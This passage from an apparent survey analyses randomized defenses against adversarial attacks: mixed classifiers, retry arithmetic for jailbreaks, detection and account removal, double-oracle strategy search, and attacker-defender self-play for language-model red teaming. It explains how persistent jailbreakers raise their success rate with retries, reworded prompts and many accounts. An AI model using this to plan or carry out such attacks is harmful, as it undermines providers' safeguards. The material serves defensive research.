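Mixing helps in the first case, does nothing in the second and is worse than using A in the third. Over a test set, the attack's success rate against the mixture is the average of its rates against A and B, minus half the share of images in the first case. If attacks succeed on 50% of images against A and 70% against B, the average is 60%, so the mixture beats A only if more than 20% of the images are in the first case. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives general conditions under which a mixture beats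 every classifier in the set it draws from.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the points are blue and lie at 0. The rest are red and lie at −1 or 1 in equal numbers. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "red" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Under attack, either classifier alone gets every point wrong. If the defender picks one by a coin toss, the attacker can still make every red point be misclassified, but he has to move each blue point left or right before he knows which classifier he faces. He therefore succeeds on blue points only half the time, and the overall error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

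They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, the game has an approximate equilibrium when both sides may randomize. For any positive amount, however small, there is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than that amount by deviating. An exact Nash equilibrium exists whenever the defender has an optimal mixture, as she does when she chooses from a finite set of networks. In that case, an attacker who sees her mixture first does no better than one who must commit to his own randomized attack before she chooses.

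The theorem does not quantify the benefit of a mixture. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, updating each network on attacks against the current mixture. Robust accuracy was only a little over one percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

### When attacks cost the attacker something

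Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had earlier proved stronger results for a different game. Their attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image he alters or in proportion to the size of the change. With two classes, this game has no Nash equilibrium in which both the classifier and the attack are deterministic. No matter how the defender retrains her classifier against the current best attack, a different attack becomes the best.

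They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower worst-case risk when the risk includes the attacker's penalty. The defender constructs this mixture by finding the best attack on her classifier, then the best classifier against that attack, and randomizing between the two classifiers. She has to give the original enough weight because the new one has its own weaknesses.

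Pinot and colleagues built a randomized mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the first network adversarially, trained the second on adversarial examples made for the first, and used the second 20% of the time. They reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On ordinary images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

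A simple calculation casts doubt on the 55%. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and attacks only the first. If the first is as robust as the network they tested alone, it is right 42% of the time. Even if the second network is always right, the mixture's accuracy is at most

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%.

The attack in their test, although designed for mixtures, was therefore probably weaker than an ordinary attack on one of the two networks.

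Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, confirmed that these mixtures are more vulnerable than Pinot and colleagues had reported. They concluded that attacks based on the average gradient are poorly suited to mixtures of a few networks. In the example with red and blue points, a step to the left from 0 raises one classifier's error and lowers the other's by the same amount. The average gradient is therefore zero and the attack never moves the point, even though moving it far enough in either direction would succeed half the time.

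Their own attack, ARC, instead estimates the direction that would change each network's output and uses those estimates to update the image. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduced a stronger version, ARC-R. The attacker still aims to fool as much of the mixture as possible with one image. Following the average gradient achieves this against thousands of similar transformations, but it can fail against two very different networks. The small gain Meunier and colleagues reported may also be too high, because they too tested their mixtures with attacks on the average.

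### Replacing the mixture with a fixed rule

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. With two equally likely networks that label photographs "cat" or "dog", the argument needs only two fixed rules. The table gives failure rates under attack for a photograph of a cat:

| Most networks that one change can fool | Mixture | "Cat" unless both say "dog" | "Dog" unless both say "cat" |
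|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a photograph of a dog, the last two columns are swapped. In every row, the mixture's failure rate is the average of the two rules' rates. The same is true over the whole test set, so at least one of the rules fails no more often than the mixture.

In the example with red and blue points, the better rule answers "red" only if both classifiers do. They never both answer "red", so the rule always answers "blue" and is wrong half the time, while the mixture is wrong 75% of the time under attack. When nobody attacks, however, the rule is less accurate than the mixture, at 50% instead of 75%.

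This is consistent with the finding that mixtures can help, because a mixture can beat every network in a given set and still lose to a rule outside that set, such as one that combines the networks' answers. It is also consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker incurs a penalty for altering an image. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 times the value of a success. If he can fool only one of the two networks at a time, attacking the mixture isn't worthwhile, because he succeeds only half the time. Against either fixed rule, he would attack the images on which he is certain to succeed. A mixture can therefore deter him when no deterministic rule of this kind does.

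The rule has to run both networks on every image, while the mixture runs only one. But an attacker gains nothing by sending the rule the same image again. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, while keeping their performance.

It is easy to mistake the benefit of a stricter decision rule for a benefit of randomness. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) describes a spam filter with three decision trees, each of which checks a few features of an email. A spammer has to change two features to get past a majority of the trees. If a randomized filter picks two particular trees and accepts an email only when both approve, the spammer has to change three. A filter that always used those two trees would also force the spammer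 to change three, so the extra protection in this example comes from requiring both trees to agree.

### Noise that does not need to be secret

Newer work on adversarial examples still uses randomness, but mainly in a different role. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes two main approaches to robustness, adversarial training and *randomized smoothing*. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input and gives the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, then provably no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the answer.

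In randomized smoothing, the noise averages out small, isolated regions where the classifier is wrong. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and the distribution of the noise. Beyond simple linear classifiers, however, enough noise to remove those regions also causes many new errors. Adversarial training avoids this problem but may fail against attacks that the defender did not anticipate in training. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the guarantee to inputs with both discrete and continuous parts, such as text with an image, when the attacker may make limited changes to both.

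## What repeated attempts do to a randomized defense

A smuggler caught at a checkpoint at Los Angeles airport goes to jail, so a patrol that catches half of all smugglers may deter most of them. A filter that stops nine jailbreaks in ten may only cause a short delay, because someone whose jailbreak is blocked can send it again a second later.

### Free attempts and costly ones

Suppose each attempt meets a fresh draw from the defender's mixture and succeeds with probability *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

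1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Cutting *p* from 5% to 1% only means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts. If he loses nothing by trying and can try without limit, he eventually succeeds whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose that after each failure the defender removes him with probability *d*, for example by closing his account. Let *S* be his chance of succeeding before that happens. He succeeds at once with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) he fails but keeps his account, and is back where he started. So *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives

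*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.2, his chance is 21%, however many attempts he is willing to make.

The next table assumes that each configuration has its own jailbreak, which always breaks it and never works on the others. The attacker has one of these jailbreaks and keeps sending it, and the defender picks a configuration at random for each attempt.

| Equally likely configurations | Success with no removal | Success with *d* = 0.2 | Success with *d* = 1 |
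|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 100% | 21% | 5% |

Randomization and detection therefore make each other more effective. If there is only one configuration, the first attempt succeeds and the defender has no failure to detect. Using many configurations makes attempts fail, but this only delays an attacker whom the defender never removes.

An attacker who can open new accounts will still succeed eventually, but he loses an average of (1 − *p*)*d*/*p* accounts first, or 3.8 in the example. Halving *p* or doubling *d* roughly doubles that number.

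A high *d* also hurts honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of their requests and each block closes the account with probability 0.2, about 18% of these users lose their accounts within 100 requests. Closing accounts at the fifth block instead would remove only about 0.3% of honest users over the same 100 requests, while the attacker's chance of success per account would be 23%, almost the same as before.

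### Drawing per query, per user or per period

The retry formula assumes a new draw for every query. The defender could instead draw once for each user, or once for everybody and keep that configuration for a day or a week. Suppose there are five equally likely configurations, each with its own jailbreak as before, and the attacker makes ten attempts without any risk of removal:

| When the defender draws | One jailbreak, one account | One jailbreak, ten accounts | All five jailbreaks, one account |
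|---|---|---|---|
| For every query | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Once per user | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| Once per period, with all ten attempts in one period | 20% | 20% | 100% |

A fixed draw works well against someone with a single jailbreak, because repeating it is pointless. It works badly against someone who has all five, since he can go through them in turn and the right one then works every time. The difference grows if he wants many harmful answers. To get ten with a fresh draw per query, he has to fail 40 times on average. With a fixed draw he fails only twice on average, while finding the right jailbreak. If each failure brings removal with probability 0.2, his chances with one account are:

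| What he has and wants | Fresh draw per query | Fixed draw per user |
|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak, one answer | 56% | 20% |
| Five jailbreaks, one answer | 56% | 67% |
| Five jailbreaks, ten answers | 0.3% | 67% |

A fixed draw also helps an attacker who has no jailbreak yet, because he can study one configuration for as long as his account lasts. When an attempt fails, he knows the wording caused the failure. With a fresh draw per query, the failure might be due to an unlucky draw, so he has to repeat each wording several times to find out. Attackers of randomized image classifiers similarly average over draws.

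An attacker with several accounts gets several draws. If one user in 20 gets a weak configuration, someone with 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Providers have faced attackers with far more accounts than that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers of access to its Claude models who replace each banned account with a new one, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, three companies used about 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. They wanted to copy the model's abilities, not find jailbreaks, but the same accounts could have given them thousands of draws. A provider that draws per user would do better to tie the draw to something harder to replace than an account, such as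 a verified identity.

When the defender draws one configuration per period for all users, extra accounts don't help an attacker, because every account faces the same configuration. But a jailbreak that works for one user also works for everyone they share it with until the next switch, so the period has to be short compared with the time it takes to find a jailbreak.

### The case for avoiding randomness

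In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used the retry formula to argue against randomized defenses for image classifiers. Their attacker submits the same altered image repeatedly and needs only one misclassification. They call this advantage the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

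If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly 95% of the time, it gets it right 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. A deterministic version, which draws its random noise once and reuses it, always gives the same answer to the same image. Both versions are equally accurate on average at the first attempt, since the fixed noise was itself a random draw. Over repeated attempts, the randomized version can only do worse on average at labeling the image correctly every time, although the fixed noise may be a bad choice for a particular image.

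To measure how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, Lucas and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through a network and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Accuracy stayed level across attempts when the noise was fixed, but fresh noise pushed it below that level at every vote size, including the 100 copies used by the defense's developers. Larger votes slow the decline but don't stop it. If the network is right on 60% of noisy copies and there are only two possible answers, a majority vote of 100 copies is right 97% of the time, but the chance that 20 such votes are all right is only 58%.

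Fresh noise might still be worth having if it made a successful image harder to find. Lucas and colleagues therefore fixed the noise in three defenses and attacked both versions with methods that follow the network's gradients:

| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under attack with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Takes a vote over noisy copies | The same as with fresh noise, from about five copies on |
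| EBM-Def | Adds noise, then moves the image toward what a model rates as typical | Nearly the same as with fresh noise |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model | 67%, compared with 88% with fresh noise |

Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the voting and the noise removal, and hardly from the randomness. This fits the first two defenses better than DiffPure, where using a single fixed noise pattern lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. Even DiffPure needed very little variety, since alternating between two noise patterns gave 83% accuracy and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. They tested repeated attempts only on randomized smoothing, so how many attempts would eliminate DiffPure's advantage is unclear.

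They also argue that randomness makes a weak defense hard to recognize. With a deterministic defense, a tester can check a grid of points in a small slice of the space around an image and compare the result with a gradient attack on the same slice. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. One run of the gradient attack found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. The defense had therefore made weaknesses harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them.

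Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, both when using a defense and when testing it. If a defense does use randomness, they recommend testing a deterministic version of it. They acknowledge that this has a drawback for randomized smoothing, which loses its mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the fixed noise.

### When failure has a price

This argument assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for failure, and Lucas and colleagues say that their model suits settings where queries are cheap and carry no risk. The best reply, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), shares two authors with their paper. It argues that a query is far worse for an attacker if the system flags it, because a flag can lead to slower service or a closed account. It proposes counting an attack's flagged queries as well as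 its total queries.

Existing attacks do much worse on this measure. The most efficient one they examined, RayS, typically needed 328 queries, of which the classifier flagged 244. If each flag had a 1% chance of closing the account, the attacker would have a 9% chance of finishing. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also argues that a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender. However, Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can buy more accounts.

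Removing attackers after failed attempts weakens the case against randomness but doesn't refute it. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and each failure has a *d* = 0.2 chance of getting the attacker removed, a persistent attacker beats the randomized defense 21% of the time. He beats a version that makes its random choice once and keeps it only 5% of the time on average, because repeating the same input can't help him. The two success rates are equal only when the first failure always ends the attack.

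But a jailbreaker can reword his input. If he tries 20 wordings, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting past a fixed filter, the chance that at least one works is again 64%. Once he finds a wording that works, it keeps working, and he can share it. A fixed defense therefore has less of an advantage against text that an attacker can freely rewrite than against a single image sent over and over.

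### How jailbreak success grows with the number of attempts

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so each query gives users a new random draw even if the provider uses only one configuration. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and old model. With one response per request, their strictest automated judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.

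A cruder test, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate at 100%, partly because it counted gibberish as a success. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, there is a 63% chance that it reports at least one false success in 100 attempts.

Success usually grows more slowly than the retry formula predicts from the average success rate. Suppose half of all requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, an average of about 5%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded but only a tenth of the hard ones, so the overall rate is 55%, compared with the 99% that the formula gives for *p* = 0.05. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak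 data on several leading models of 2024. Each request followed the formula with its own *p*, but a few very resistant requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences between requests to make forecasts. In their model, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed after *N* attempts falls in proportion to *N*^−α, where α depends on the model, the attack and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to 40% of its previous value. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The true rates were between 72% and 100% for three kinds of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both older models. One attack was less successful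 than another at the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a simple law.

Figures for newer models mostly concern prompt injections, not jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two Claude models, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 adds two more:

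| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Observed success | Retry formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The formula gives too high a value in every row, and the error is largest where an attacker had 100 attempts or more.

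A safeguard that stops most attempts may still not stop a persistent attacker. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding detectors for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The test was severe because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and faced no risk of removal. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

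The same test shows how retries expose the weakest part of a system. Another safeguard sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the detectors, all the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Although the system did not choose between the models at random, a randomized defense with one weak configuration has the same problem, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually encounter it.

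More attempts do not always help an attacker much. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with an attacker model that rewrote its request after each refusal. Most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further attempts added little. Closing accounts at the fifth failure would be too late to stop most of these attacks, so the success rate of the first few attempts matters most against such an attacker.

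## Finding the strategies to mix by double oracle and population training

To compute a minimax mixture, the defender needs a table of every attack and every configuration. For jailbreaks that table would be too large to write, because an attacker can type anything, and even a city map has more routes than a computer can store. The defender can instead start with a small table and add only strategies that one side would want to use.

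### The double-oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a method that does this. Their example is a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot should randomize its path, but there are far too many paths to list. If it knew how likely each sensor placement was, however, ordinary route-finding software could quickly find the best path. McMahan and colleagues call a procedure that finds a best response an *oracle*, and their *double-oracle* algorithm uses one for each side:

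1. Give each side a list with one arbitrary action.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the listed actions, for example with a linear program. The solution is a mixture for each side.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all possible actions and not just the listed ones.
4. If neither best response improves on the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise, add both to the lists and go back to step 2.

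In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players start with rock:

| Round | Each player's list | Solution of the small game | Best response to it | Payoff of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Any action | 0 |

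Rock is useless in round 2, because paper beats it and ties with itself. The algorithm keeps rock on the list anyway, and the final mixture needs it.

Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case, since the lists grow until they contain everything. In the earlier example with two configurations, attack A succeeded 90% of the time on configuration 1 and 10% on configuration 2. Attack B succeeded 20% and 60% of the time, and attack C 30% on both. Starting from configuration 1 and attack A, the algorithm runs as follows:

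| Round | Configurations listed | Attacks listed | Defender's mixture | Best attack against it | Range for the game's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Always 1 | A, 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | A | Always 2 | B, 60% | 10% to 60% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | A and B | 1 with probability 5/12 | A or B, 43% | 43% |

Attack C never enters the list. The upper end of the range is the success rate of the best attack on the defender's current mixture. The lower end is the success rate of the attacker's current mixture against the configuration that resists it best. The defender can stop early if the range is narrow enough for her.

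McMahan and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches a minimax equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, as long as both oracles are exact. It must stop because the lists can't grow forever, and when neither side can improve, the upper and lower bounds on the game's value are equal. If it lists every action, it takes longer than solving the whole game directly, but this did not happen in their tests. In one game with 92 sensor placements, a direct linear program took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory, and double oracle took 18 seconds over 30 rounds.

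When the oracles are only approximate, the defender's search may miss a good configuration. Her mixture is then worse than it could be, but she still knows how often the best attack beats it. If the search for attacks misses the best one, however, the mixture looks safer than it is. Suppose the search in the example never finds attack B. The algorithm then stops with a mixture that uses configuration 1 at most a quarter of the time, and the best attack appears to be C, which succeeds 30% of the time. Attack B would succeed at least half the time. The result is still useful if the defender knows how far the search can fall short of the best attack, because she can add that margin to the apparent success rate.

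### Checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai

After the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of checkpoints around the city. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks a route from the coast to one of several targets, and fails if the route has a checkpoint on it. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections, the attacker has at least a trillion routes, and the police have several billion ways to place four checkpoints.

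Double oracle provably works, but it can be slow in this game because finding a best response is NP-hard for both sides. Jain and colleagues used mixed-integer programs to find exact best responses. With four checkpoints, the algorithm took 33 seconds on a map with 45 intersections, 52 minutes with 129, and 9.5 hours with 252. Stopping early helped in a test on an artificial network, where the solution's error was within 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, but an exact solution took 310.

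An earlier, faster method estimated the chance of catching the attacker by adding up the coverage of every road on his route. This counts a day twice if two checkpoints are on the route that day. On maps with 129 intersections, the method gave a suboptimal mixture in every trial, and the defender lost an average of 250 more than necessary, where the average target was worth 500. Even so, Jain and colleagues thought their own algorithm needed more work before the police could use it. *Layered Graph Security Games* also adds strategies gradually, for a broader family of games in which even computing a best response can be intractable.

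### Learned strategies and the danger of going in circles

Exact oracles are infeasible when a strategy is a neural network that responds to its observations. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with reinforcement learning. Their method, *policy-space response oracles*, keeps a population of trained networks, or policies, for each side. It plays every policy against every opposing policy, records the average payoffs in a table, and uses the table to compute a mixture for each side. It then trains a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture and adds it to that side's population.

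If each new policy trains only against the latest opponent, the method becomes *iterated best response*, which never settles in rock-paper-scissors. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock returns. Each new strategy beats the last one, so training appears to succeed, but the players are no harder to beat than when they started. Training against a mixture of all the opponents so far prevents this, because a strategy that loses to an old opponent scores lower. The mixture can weight all earlier opponents equally, as in fictitious play, or use the equilibrium of the table, as in double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also give every policy a minimum probability, so that new policies don't train against too narrow a set of opponents.

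One test of the population method used a simple game of laser tag. When two players had learned only by playing each other, pairing each with a partner from a separate but identical training run lowered their combined score by 34% on the smallest map. With a faster, parallel version of the population method, the drop was 5.5%, or 14.7% when players used only the last policy instead of the whole mixture. The mixture also did better than the last policy on the second map, but slightly worse on the third. In a small poker game, the amount an opponent could gain by exploiting the mixture stopped falling before it reached zero, so learned responses did not produce an exact equilibrium.

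### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training of an image classifier is also a game. The defender chooses the network's parameters θ, and the attacker chooses a change δ to each image *x*, within the allowed limit. The defender wants to solve

min over θ of the average over images of [max over δ of loss(θ, *x* + δ)],

where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner maximum is the attacker's best response to one particular network. In practice, the developer approximates it by following the gradient for a few steps, adjusts θ slightly to reduce the resulting loss, and repeats.

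Each adjustment responds only to attacks on the current network, so the procedure resembles training against the latest opponent. Small adjustments make large swings less likely, but the network can still lose its resistance to older attacks. The procedure also produces one network instead of a mixture. Pinot and colleagues' randomized pair of classifiers is closer to double oracle, because the second classifier is a response to an attack on the first.

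### Red teaming with a population of attackers

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers can automate it by rewarding an attacker model whenever it gets a harmful answer from a target model. But if the target never changes, the attacker tends to repeat whatever worked first. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, cite earlier work in which 78% of the attacks came from just two topics.

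Ma and colleagues apply the population idea to conversations of several turns. Their method keeps a set of attacker models as stand-ins for human experts with different backgrounds, and repeatedly solves a small game between the two sides' models to decide how to mix them. New models train against these mixtures, and a diversity measure discourages attackers that duplicate existing ones. They prove that the procedure approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also found many strategies that beat one another in cycles, and a population helps most when strategies do this.

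### Self-play between an attacker and a defender

Most newer work trains one attacker and one defender together. A typical round begins with a request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. The attacker rewrites it, the defender answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker scores by getting a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

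In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. A theorem for the method, Self-RedTeam, shows that at a Nash equilibrium the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, which scores less than zero, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better to refuse. The safety guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, but in practice training did not reach one.

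Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 requests. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, with some ordinary conversation data in both kinds of training. The attacks come from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and the harmless requests are worded to look like jailbreaks:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74% | 0.8% |
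| Defender only, on a fixed set of attacks | 51% | 1.2% |
| Self-play | 37% | 3.1% |

Self-play without the conversation data cut successful attacks to 27%, but a standard measure of answer quality fell from 37% to 21%. Training against a moving defender also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

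Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that a model playing both roles must learn opposite goals with the same parameters. They use two models and take turns updating them, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *CHASE* (2026) also alternates, and neither of its models has access to the other's parameters. Wen and colleagues aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses. They first use written examples to teach the attacker to plan, because an ordinary model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests.

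Their comparison of simpler versions on Qwen2.5-7B shows what the game contributes:

| Training | Successful attacks | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plainly worded harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 70% | 1% | 6% |
| Harmful requests without an attacker | 13% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Attacker that never changes | 13% | 8% | 19% |
| Attacker and defender both learn | 20% | 3% | 6% |

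The full game blocked fewer attacks than either simpler version, so it would look like the worst of the three if judged by attack success alone. But its defender wrongly refused far fewer requests overall.

### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

Training one attacker and one defender in alternation can still cycle through the same strategies. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that the attacker settles on a few tricks and the defender forgets attacks it no longer meets. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) considers one possible reason the attacker's range narrows, which is that successful attacks are less varied than the attacks a model generates. Rewarding success would then narrow what the attacker tries next.

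Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and give the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. To train the defender, they keep a pool of past successful attacks and mix some into each round. If a stored attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, its estimated success rate is (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). Both counts shrink by 10% each round, because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. The method chooses attacks with high estimates more often but sometimes retests uncertain ones, so a single lucky refusal does not remove a dangerous attack. The pool serves much the same purpose as a population of old opponents, but it stores individual prompts, which take less storage than whole attacker models.

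The next table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that none of the defenders trained against. In the multi-turn test, an attacker succeeds if any of ten strategies works on a request:

| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo | Multi-turn attacks | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plainly worded harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
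| Original model | 70% | 75% | 95% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44% | 67% | 90% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| MAGIC | 20% | 55% | 85% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| DACE | 7% | 43% | 79% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The first column probably makes MAGIC and DACE look better than they are, because the same judge scored it and supplied their training reward. A different judge scored the AutoDAN-Turbo results, where the gains are much smaller. DACE also has worse side effects on some models. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of disguised harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 4%.

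There is good evidence that DACE reduced forgetting. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, at most 1.9% of attacks succeeded. DACE's attacker also kept improving, averaging a 68% success rate against four models not used in its training. MAGIC's attacker ended at 14%, below the 33% of an untrained attacker.

### One defender instead of a mixture

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE each produce a single defender that every user would face, because in their games the defender answers after seeing the prompt. A perfect defender would therefore have a best answer to each prompt and no reason to randomize. Randomizing helps when every available defender has weaknesses and the provider must choose one before the attack arrives, as with the configurations in the double-oracle example.

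To find a mixture, a provider could save several trained defenders, measure how often each attacker beats each of them, and solve the resulting game for both sides' mixtures. It could then train the next defender against the attackers' mixture, as in policy-space response oracles. Successive versions from one training run would take the least compute to produce, but they might add little, because models that share their initial training can have nearly identical weaknesses.

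## Mixing safeguards against jailbreakers of language models

Police randomize because an officer can't stand at every gate at once. Software doesn't have this limit, so a provider with two filters can run both on every request instead of choosing one at random each time. The provider therefore has to decide whether to randomize before using security games to work out how to do it well.

### How a provider fits the model

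| Security game | Provider of a language model |
|---|---|
| Assignment of guards | A configuration: one version of the model with its refusal training, standing instructions and filters |
| Target | A jailbreak |
| Watching the patrols | Sending test prompts and noting which ones fail |
| Attack | Using a jailbreak that works, or publishing it |
| Coverage probability | The share of attempts in which a jailbreak fails |
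| The draw | The configuration that handles a particular request |

The provider looks for the minimax strategy, as in the patrol games, but several of the model's assumptions fit airport patrols better than they fit chatbots.

A jailbreak can be any text, so a jailbreaker has far more options than an attacker choosing among an airport's fixed number of terminals. The 2026 survey *SoK* lists 34 published attack methods and only 20 defenses, and some of the attack methods can produce more than 100 different prompts for one harmful request. A provider can keep its payoff table finite by listing methods instead of prompts, but the resulting mixture of safeguards is optimal only against the listed methods.

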